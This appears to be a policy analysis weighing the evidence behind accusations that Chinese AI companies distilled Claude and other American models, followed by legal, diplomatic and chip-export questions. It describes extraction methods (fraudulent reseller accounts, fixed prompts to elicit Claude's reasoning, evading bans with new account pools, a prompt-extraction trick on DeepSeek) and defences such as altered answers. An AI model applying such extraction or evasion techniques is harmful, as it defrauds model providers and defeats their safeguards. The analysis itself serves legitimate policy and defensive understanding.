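4. How much did the training improve the model?

Whether a company broke Anthropic's rules, whether it trained on Claude's answers, and how much it gained from doing so are separate questions. Engineers at a Chinese company might use Claude through a reseller just to write software, which breaks Anthropic's rules but is not distillation. A company might also train on Claude's answers and gain very little.

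### The accusations in order

DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to come under suspicion. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI began raising the matter privately at about the same time, Taipei Times (2026) reported.

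OpenAI made its allegations in a memo to the House committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026. Seetharaman and Arámburo, reporting for Reuters, quote the memo as saying that accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" reached OpenAI's models through outside services that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the models' answers for distillation. In testimony to the same committee in April, Mahmood quoted another phrase from the memo, "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". The quoted passages don't give the number of accounts or requests.

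In its own 2026 report on distillation, which Toner cited to the Senate, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning but did not name the culprit. The report makes it more believable that such campaigns happen, but it does not add to the case against any particular company.

Anthropic published the first detailed counts on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total but did not break that number down by company, except to attribute hundreds of them to Moonshot.

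The White House made its own allegations on 23 April in NSTM-4, a memorandum to the heads of federal departments described in Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America*. The memorandum attributes the campaigns to foreign entities "principally based in China", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. It names no companies, as Defense One (2026) noted. A State Department cable from the same spring named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies in Anthropic's report. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that the cable asked American diplomats to raise the subject with other governments.

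In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Anthropic alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then issued their joint advisory on 8 September. The title the NSA announced refers to "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns" by China-based AI companies. The agencies alleged that six companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The details below come from two accounts of the advisory, SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The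 Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, since late 2024 | Training V3 and R1, with data on reasoning, legal work and agent tasks |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, GPT and Gemini models, since at least mid-2025 | Training Kimi K2 on GPT-4o data and Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5 data |
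| Alibaba | Claude models and GPT-5, in late 2025 | Improving customer service and agent work in its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning and reinforcement learning data for its M2 model |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 models, in late 2025 and early 2026 | Coding and agent abilities for its Step 4 model |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by mid-2026 | Step-by-step reasoning |

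By 10 September Anthropic had published a second and much larger set of counts, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It attributed campaigns to seven companies, including Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies had not named. The periods differ so much that a daily average is more useful than the totals:

| Company | February report | September report | Average per day, September report |
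|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | About 20,000 |
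| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges. SCSP's October total of 44.8 million equals the February and June figures combined, so it seems to leave out the September report.

### Did the traffic occur?

The best evidence would be the American companies' server logs, which record each request and the account that sent it. Cloud companies that resell the models have separate records of some of the traffic. Anthropic has published totals and a few sample prompts, but not the logs. An outside auditor could check a sample of the logs without publishing customers' data, but none of the accusers has announced an audit.

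The traffic described in the allegations very probably occurred. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each described similar campaigns against their own models. Anthropic also gave its figures for Alibaba to senators, who can ask to see the records behind them. No accused company is known to have disputed a specific count.

The amount of traffic is less certain, partly because Anthropic does not define an "exchange". An agent fixing a program may send hundreds of requests in one session, so a million exchanges could be a million separate questions or a few thousand long tasks.

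Anthropic also has to distinguish distillation from other uses of Claude. It does not sell Claude in China, so ordinary programmers there go through resellers too. In February it described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. To detect distillation, Anthropic looks for repetition, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

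That pattern is suspicious, but a large business or a team running benchmarks can also send repetitive requests. SecureWorld warns that rules based on behaviour can miss distillers and flag legitimate customers. Wrongly flagging a customer would matter more if companies followed the agencies' advice to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web points out that the customer would get worse answers and have no way to know.

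The Alibaba figures show how much a count can change. The June letter and the September report overlap in May and early June, so adding their totals could count some exchanges twice. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter took place in May or later, Anthropic would have counted about 122 million between 6 June and the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the rate in the letter. Either the campaign grew rapidly after Anthropic wrote to the Senate, or Anthropic later recognised traffic that it had missed or had not linked to Alibaba.

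### Who sent it?

When someone buys access through a reseller under false names, their real name does not appear in the logs, so investigators have to connect the accounts to each other and then to a company. Shared payment methods and synchronised activity can show that one operator controls many accounts. To identify the operator, investigators need evidence that links the accounts to a real company or person, such as an address on a company network or a detail about an employee.

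In February, Anthropic described the kinds of evidence it used but did not publish the evidence itself. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. Information attached to the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic identified MiniMax from similar technical information and checked the timing against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also said that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own services.

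Together, these clues are fairly strong. A stranger would have little reason to imitate a Moonshot executive while collecting training data. But a link to an employee does not show that the company ordered the work, especially when the number of requests is small. It is hard to imagine employees privately paying for Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges, which would cost a great deal even at a reseller's discount.

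One company's total may include another's if Anthropic didn't correctly divide the traffic from shared resellers. Anthropic found that some accounts in the second of Alibaba's two main pools were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It also reports that Alibaba used Claude to help build Alibaba's own systems for developing models, but doesn't say how many of the 151 million exchanges were for that work.

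The advisory is only partly independent evidence for the allegations. The agencies repeat the detail about MiniMax and the 24 hours, and they cite industry reports about reseller networks. They also describe a method of extracting reasoning that Anthropic reported in February. On these points, the advisory and Anthropic are probably one source.

The agencies add allegations about GPT, Gemini and Grok, involving activity that Anthropic could not have seen on its own servers. Their account of Alibaba concerns late 2025, while Anthropic's counts begin in spring 2026, so the two cover different periods. The allegations against StepFun appear only in the advisory, and those against Xiaomi and SenseTime come only from Anthropic.

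### Did the companies train on the answers?

The direct evidence is in the accused companies' own training data and records of training runs. An American company can see only what someone requested from its models and sometimes what they said they would do with the output.

The content of the requests can show whether a company was collecting training data. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's software added a fixed instruction to each request so that Claude would write out its reasoning before its answer, and Alibaba then converted the transcripts into training examples. Zhipu sent reasoning it had already collected back to Claude for cleaning, processing 770,609 exchanges this way in ten days. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. A company that uses Claude in these ways is almost certainly preparing training data. If Anthropic has described the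 requests accurately, the main uncertainty is which finished models the data went into.

Anthropic makes firmer claims about some companies than others. It states as fact that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but says Zhipu "likely" used Claude's outputs to train its models. The September report's evidence against MiniMax is that it used a shell company to run a reseller service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set up the service to collect customers' exchanges. That is a reasonable guess, but a company might also resell access just to make money.

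Moonshot and DeepSeek are accused of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 in ten days and showed Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using Kimi. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Moonshot may also have forwarded requests to give customers better answers or reduce the load on its own computers, so the number of forwarded requests doesn't measure how much training data it collected.

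Outsiders could test this claim without Anthropic's help. Both companies publish models that anyone can run, so a customer could send the same unusual questions to the paid service, to a downloaded copy of the same model and to Claude. If the paid service's answers repeatedly resembled Claude's and differed from the downloaded copy's, that would support the accusation. The test would work only while the company was still forwarding requests, and only for the kinds of customer whose requests it forwarded.

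A finished model may also show statistical traces of its teacher, such as a preference for the same unusual phrases or the same mistakes on difficult questions. Investigators would have to compare it with several possible teachers and with models from before the alleged campaign. A provider could strengthen the test by adding a harmless peculiarity to the answers it sends to suspicious accounts, then looking for it in the competitor's next model.

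Neither Anthropic report includes a test of this kind. Researchers at the security firm Wallarm found an early hint about DeepSeek when they tricked its model into revealing its instructions. According to the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*, they thought the result "seemed to indicate" a transfer of knowledge from OpenAI's models. This is weak evidence, because the web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, and a model trained on it can pick up ChatGPT's habits, or even its name, without deliberate distillation.

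Release dates provide a simple check on the advisory. SecureWorld's summary connects DeepSeek's campaign to V3 and R1, which came out in December 2024 and January 2025. But most of the American models it lists, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out later, so they could have contributed only to later versions of V3 and R1. Of the listed models, only some versions of GPT-4 were available in time for the original versions.

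The claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5 also needs more support. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Kimi K3 was on public leaderboards in July. A few weeks is enough time to add some examples near the end of training, but not to build a model around them. In its September report, Anthropic says the campaigns it attributed targeted its Opus models. It describes only one attempt on Fable in detail, by Zhipu, which eventually gave up. The agencies may have evidence about Moonshot that Anthropic didn't publish, but the two public accounts do not match well on this point.

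### How much did the models improve?

None of the accusers has published a measurement of how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation could produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. But Anthropic gives no scores, and experiments on its own models would not show what Alibaba gained from the data.

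The published evidence doesn't establish the accusers' strong claims about how much distillation has helped the Chinese companies. Anthropic wrote in February that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The agencies go further and call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop AI. But a company could send American models millions of requests and still make most of its progress through its own pretraining and reinforcement learning.

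The larger September counts make a substantial effect more plausible. At a cautious 2,000 tokens per exchange, 190 million exchanges would contain 380 billion tokens, 19 times as many as in the example answers that Nathan Lambert's team used for Olmo 3. The change is greatest for DeepSeek. Lambert expected its campaign of 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect, but Anthropic now alleges 80 times as many in two weeks of July. Some of those exchanges may be customers' requests that DeepSeek forwarded and never used for training.

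Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is the most important case for safety because CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic says that before GLM-5.3 was released, Zhipu wrote hacking puzzles from public lists of software flaws, had another American company's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. The timing and subject fit an effort to improve GLM-5.3. But Zhipu could also have trained the model by letting it attempt the same puzzles, and outsiders cannot tell how much each method contributed.

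The agencies also say that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data" from distillation. The figure is a poor guide to what V3 cost, but DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that it excluded earlier research and experiments. Adding the price of the distilled answers would barely change the figure, because buying answers costs so little compared with training a model. Distillation would have spared DeepSeek the much larger expense of building the American models, but nobody has worked out what share of that expense to count.

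### What the agencies say about Beijing

The agencies said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory and described the awareness as an inference. Some headlines went further, such as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, which names China as the accused instead of the companies.

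"Awareness" can also mean only that the Chinese government knew of the allegations. It certainly did by September 2026, because newspapers had reported accusations against DeepSeek since January 2025 and Chinese officials had answered questions about them. It would be more serious if officials had known of the campaigns from the beginning and allowed them to continue, or had asked for the results. Messages between a company and a ministry could show that, as could a government grant that paid for distilled data. The agencies may have secret intelligence of this kind, but the advisory doesn't present any.

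Anthropic's September report contains some evidence in the other direction. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, including requests from a user with probable links to the Chinese military, an engineer at a large state-owned company and people building a system for a city police force. These customers apparently did not know that their data was going to an American company. This gives Beijing its own reason to find out whether the allegation is true, though it does not show what senior officials knew.

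### What the accused have said

The companies have said very little. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly to Anthropic's February report when the press covered it, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. None of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment from the reporters who first covered it. Alibaba did not immediately comment on the September counts, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

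Lawyers will usually advise a company to say nothing about an accusation that could lead to sanctions, so silence is not an admission of guilt. But it leaves Anthropic's specific claims without a direct answer.

In 2025, during peer review of its R1 paper for *Nature*, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, which include text by other AI systems. This is a clear denial of one part of the charge for R1, but it does not cover the traffic that Anthropic reported a year later.

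The Chinese government has denied the accusations in general terms. Its Washington embassy called the White House's April claim "pure slander". In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, described the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The commerce ministry replied on 9 September that the allegations were groundless and had no legal basis (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones.

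By calling the allegations groundless, the ministry denies that the companies did what the agencies describe. Its other argument, that distillation is a common practice, concerns whether the conduct was wrong, so it would matter even if the companies did it. Neither argument addresses the fake accounts or the links to employees. A Chinese negotiator who wanted to contest the facts could ask a named company whether its staff used Claude during the dates Anthropic gives.

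Chen and Li also write that the advisory "provided no evidence", which is partly fair. The agencies list the models, methods and approximate dates for each company, but outsiders cannot check the underlying records.

Other Chinese rebuttals also address motives more than events. After Anthropic's letter about Alibaba, Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, told Global Times that the allegations reflected anxiety about American technological hegemony (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic accused SenseTime less than three months later.

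### What the accusers have to gain

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with the companies they accuse. Cheap Chinese models take customers from them, and government action against those models would help their business. In its February report, Anthropic also says that the distillation campaigns strengthen the case for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, has a financial interest too.

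These interests are a reason to be careful with words such as "attack" and with any claim about how much Chinese progress depends on American models. The accusers chose what to count, which examples to publish and when to publish them.

The same interests do not make the traffic counts false. The victim of a fraud usually has the best records of it, and nobody but Anthropic can see most of these requests. Anthropic also admits embarrassing details in its reports, including that some attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning succeeded and that Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first.

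Not all American companies support the campaign against distillation. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive published a letter on 24 July that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. They asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate ways of developing models with taking data without permission. These companies have interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to model developers and Hugging Face distributes open-weight models. In Caixin Global's summary, the signatories dispute the proposed remedies, not the facts of any alleged distillation campaign.

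### Documented, inferred and unknown

In this table, "documented" means that an accuser has published a specific account, even if outsiders have not checked it.

| Question | Documented | Inferred | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the traffic occur? | Anthropic's counts for six companies | Which requests in mixed reseller traffic were for distillation | What an independent check of the logs would find |
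| Who sent it? | The kinds of clue Anthropic used, such as shared payments and links to staff | That the eight companies were responsible | How much of each total belongs to other users of the same resellers |
| Did they train on it? | Anthropic's descriptions of requests that produced or cleaned training data | That particular models, such as Qwen 3.7 or Kimi K3, learned from the answers | Which answers each company used, and how many |
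| How much did it help? | Gains from distillation in published experiments on other models | That some of the Chinese models improved | The size of the improvement, and whether distillation is the "core" of any company's work |
| What did Beijing know? | The agencies' phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" | That officials knew of the campaigns themselves | Who knew, since when, and whether anyone in government ordered or paid for them |

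## How to handle distillation and the charge of hegemony in the talks

Nobody outside the companies can yet measure how much distilling Claude contributed to Qwen or Kimi, but the two governments still have to deal with the dispute. Washington calls large-scale distillation theft and wants it to stop. Beijing rejects the charge and points out that the United States also controls the best AI chips. Each side could accept the strong parts of the other's case, but never the weak ones.

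### The American case

American developers spend heavily on chips, researchers and expert-written data, and they sell their models' answers on condition that customers do not use them to build competing models. In the September advisory, the agencies accuse Chinese companies of breaching those terms by routing requests "through multiple pathways to gain unauthorized access", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). American officials call this theft because a company that gives a false name gets answers that nobody would knowingly have sold it.

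They also argue that distillation undercuts export controls. An American model's answers are partly a product of computing power, so a company that buys millions of them gets some of the benefit of that power without importing chips. In CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, suspects China of deliberately staying six to 12 months behind for what he estimates is 5 to 10% of the cost. He thinks it will overtake the United States once American investment falters.

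The safety argument against distillation is that it may copy a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Representative George Whitesides, a Democrat who sponsors a bill with Harrigan, argues that every month without copying gives more time to build safeguards. Huxiu reports that Americans also fear the extracted abilities will reach China's military and intelligence services.

American officials disagree about how much is at stake. On the day of the advisory, Bessent told an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". If he is right, distillation threatens American companies' profits more than their lead. Harrigan, however, fears for the lead itself. This disagreement affects what Washington should ask for. A promise that protects revenue would cover all competing models, but one that protects safety could focus on a few abilities, such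 as hacking.

### The Chinese case

China's commerce ministry defends distillation as a neutral technique. It also said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models in their own research and training, Chen and Li report. The ministry therefore sees a double standard when Washington calls the same practice an attack.

In its September reply to the advisory, it also accused the United States of technological hegemony, seeking a monopoly over computing power and trying to suppress competition. A Chinese negotiator could build a strong argument from this. American companies design the best chips, and the US government decides who may buy them. American AI developers trained their early models on other people's writing, mostly without asking. Now that they lead, their terms of service forbid competitors to train on their models' outputs, and three security agencies treat a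 breach of those terms as a threat to national security. A Chinese company that cannot buy enough chips has to make do with less computing power, and training on the outputs of existing models is an obvious way to do that.

Chinese commentators see a commercial motive behind the American position. Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. By early September, its users had used Chinese models more heavily than American ones for 19 weeks in a row. OpenRouter's customers are mainly developers who shop around, so the figures do not cover most ChatGPT users, but they show why American companies might welcome protection from cheap competitors. Almost 200 American start-ups, however, have asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models.

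The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, gave a different reply. She attributed China's progress in AI to "self-reliance" and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). An American negotiator could respond that if Chinese companies made this progress without much help from American models, they would lose little by giving up the fake accounts.

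### What the law covers

The law does not clearly support calling distillation "theft". "Freeriding", the term in the title of Fedasiuk's *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), is closer to what the law supports. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught", and the answer differs between branches of law.

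Contract law gives the American companies their clearest claim. A customer who accepts terms that forbid training a competitor, and then trains one, has breached the contract, which leads to damages but is not in itself a crime. But a Chinese developer that went through a reseller may never have accepted the terms itself, and false names make it hard to know whom to sue. The United States and China also have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments.

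The main American law on computer access, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who enter computers without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break it by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. A paying customer who trains a model on Claude's answers therefore probably does not break this law. Someone who returns under a new name after a ban is more likely to break it. In 2016 a federal appeals court found that Power Ventures had broken the law by continuing to enter Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP address. Anthropic says Alibaba moved its traffic to new accounts after a ban, which would resemble that case. Huxiu points out that American prosecutors can seldom reach defendants overseas.

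Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner keeps confidential. A model's parameters and hidden reasoning probably qualify, but answers that the company sells to millions of customers hardly do. American law allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it operates. But it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, so the false accounts could decide a case. The company would still have to prove a link between the answers it lost and the abilities of its competitor's model, which Huxiu considers hard to do.

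Copyright is the accusers' weakest legal claim. The US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that text a machine writes in response to ordinary prompts has no human author and so no copyright. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms also assign any rights in an answer to the customer. A Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture in 2023, but gave it to the person who wrote the prompts, not the company that made the model.

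The commerce ministry's reply that the accusations lack any legal basis also goes too far. China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as revised in 2025, forbids a business to use fraud or bypass technical controls to obtain data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business. A court would have to decide whether a model's answers count as such data. Chinese companies have also not always thought that everyone should be free to distil. When Alibaba first published Qwen models in August 2023, its licence forbade using them or their output to improve any other large language model.

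In both countries, then, the case against the fake accounts is much stronger than the case that Anthropic owns what Claude writes, so American negotiators would do better to complain about deception than about stolen abilities. They also need a definition of a distillation attack. Harrigan and Whitesides' bill would direct NIST to write voluntary guidance against such attacks, and CyberScoop notes that the agency would first have to define the term.

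### Whether there is a double standard

American companies build on Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company's customer service relied heavily on Qwen, and the coding company Cursor acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was using other companies' open models, including Qwen, to train a new model.

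These examples do not show a double standard, because the Chinese developers had published the models for others to use. DeepSeek's licence for R1 names distillation as a permitted use. The comparison would be fair if an American company had used false accounts to distil a closed Chinese model. In Chen and Li's account of the ministry's July statement, the ministry names no such company. If the ministry knows of such a case, presenting it would strengthen its argument considerably.

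The ministry has a better point about the use of Chinese models in general. American politicians who describe them as products of theft have to explain why American companies are allowed to profit from them. A ban would hurt the start-ups that asked for continued access, while leaving the models available to the rest of the world.

The American companies' own training data is more embarrassing. CyberScoop reports that media organisations, artists and others have filed many lawsuits accusing the companies of training on their work without permission or payment. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic, which has published more accusations of distillation than any other company, then agreed to pay authors about $1.5 billion.

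Anthropic could answer that a distilled model competes directly with the model it learned from, whereas Claude does not replace the novels in its training data. American courts consider harm to the original's market when they decide whether copying is fair, so the distinction has some legal weight. Authors reply that AI-written text competes with theirs too. Another difference is that the authors could seek payment in an American court, a remedy that would be hard to use against a company in Hangzhou.

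Chinese developers are in no better position to complain about the use of books as training data, since they also trained on large amounts of text from the web. Companies in both countries took freely from writers and would prefer that others not do the same to them. The double-standard argument therefore discredits the use of the word "theft" for distillation, but it doesn't justify lying about who is buying access to a model.

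### The chip rules as they stand

Chinese companies can legally buy some advanced American chips. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Trump had announced the change a month earlier, on condition that the US government receive a quarter of the revenue. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In November, according to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. He said there had been a "paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chips.

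A Chinese company could also rent better chips in another country, and on 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, moved to stop this. Its new rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China.

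BIS measures this by total processing performance, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The rule applies above a total of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of similar speed, almost three times as many. A Chinese company can still rent enough for experiments and small models, but not for a large training run. The rule counts sites together if they are networked to work as one, so splitting the work between them does not avoid the limit.

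Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will pass them on to China. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt. A week later BIS added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had occurred.

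The official reason for the remote-access rule is that renting a chip abroad has the same effect as importing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as closing a loophole in existing national security restrictions. Washington has feared since 2022 that Chinese companies will use the chips to build military as well as civilian AI.

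Unusually, the same press release describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Commerce still issues the licences, but the Treasury, which leads the AI talks, has now written the chip rule that Beijing objects to most.

### Whether the chip rules support the charge of hegemony

The chip rules are much better evidence for China's complaint than the distillation advisory. In the advisory, the agencies mostly tell American companies how to protect their own services, and a company in any country may refuse a customer. The November rule affects companies that have no dispute with Washington. A Malaysian company that owns a data centre in Malaysia may need American permission to get chips for a Chinese customer. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called this "economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's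 *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

Two details support his argument. First, a Singaporean company in Singapore needs a licence to receive advanced chips, but an American-owned company there may not need one. BIS can reply that it finds American companies easier to supervise, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage. Second, the US government takes a share of the revenue from the H200 sales it allows, which is odd for a product it considers dangerous.

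The security rationale is still serious. The same chips can train models that design medicines and models that break into power grids, so it is hard to restrict the chips without also restricting harmless uses. Controls that applied only inside China would have little effect if a Chinese company could rent the same machines in Johor. The rule exempts some commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. Otherwise, it mainly depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on what the company is building.

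"Monopoly over computing power" is an exaggeration. China makes its own AI chips, and if Bessent is right about the orders, its companies are passing up chips they could buy. He also thinks China's chip industry is "many years behind", which suggests that American control over the best chips will last for some time. That control has a large effect on Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

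The ministry is right that US policy suppresses competitors, and partly right that it is meant to. American officials openly want to stay ahead, and they describe the lead as a security matter. AsiaOne reports that Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A policy can be meant to protect both the country and its companies, as the companies know. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic again cited unauthorised distillation when it asked for tighter export controls.

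None of this excuses the alleged fake accounts, and those accounts do not justify every chip rule. A delegation that accepts both points will have more to negotiate about than one that uses each issue to dismiss complaints about the other.

### What each side has done or threatened

Washington has talked a great deal about distillation but has punished almost nobody for it. Nearly all its binding measures rest on other grounds:

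| American measure | About distillation? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory of 8 September | Yes | Advice to companies, without penalties |
| Ban on DeepSeek in civilian federal agencies | No: national security in general | In force |
| Sanctions on five Chinese entities, 19 October | No: files stolen from Google | In force |
| Remote-access chip rule, 16 November | No: computing power | In force, with public comments open until 19 January |
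| Entity List additions, including Megaspeed | No: risk of chip diversion | Final rule |
| H.R. 8283, on the theft of AI models | Yes | Not known to have become law |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Yes | Proposed in the House in October |
| Defence bill for 2027, with three chip acts | No: chips and chipmaking machines | Final text published on 8 December, votes to come |

The October sanctions concern the theft of trade secrets from Google, though they are easy to mistake for a response to distillation. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control announced them in *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that they relate to Ding Linwei, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of copying over 2,000 pages of confidential files.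 The targets are a company he founded and the start-up investor MiraclePlus, along with its funds. Taking an employer's documents is a much clearer case of theft than distillation, which involves asking a model questions.

The DeepSeek ban became public the same day, although the order dates from late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The commerce ministry protested both measures in one statement and demanded that Washington withdraw its restrictions.

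Some American politicians and commentators want to put the accused developers on the Entity List. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that this had not happened. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still calling for such listings and for Congress to pass H.R. 8283, which would use export controls and sanctions against foreign distillers. Huxiu had reported in July that the House had passed the bill. If so, it still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

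Congress is closer to acting on chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is the final text that negotiators from both chambers prepared. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that the bill includes those three acts, and cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the bill goes to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to votes in both chambers.

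As first introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced AI chips to China much as it can block arms sales, the Chip Security Act would require ways to check where exported chips are, and the Match Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking machines. If the AI Overwatch Act becomes law as introduced, Bessent will no longer be able to promise chips on the administration's authority alone.

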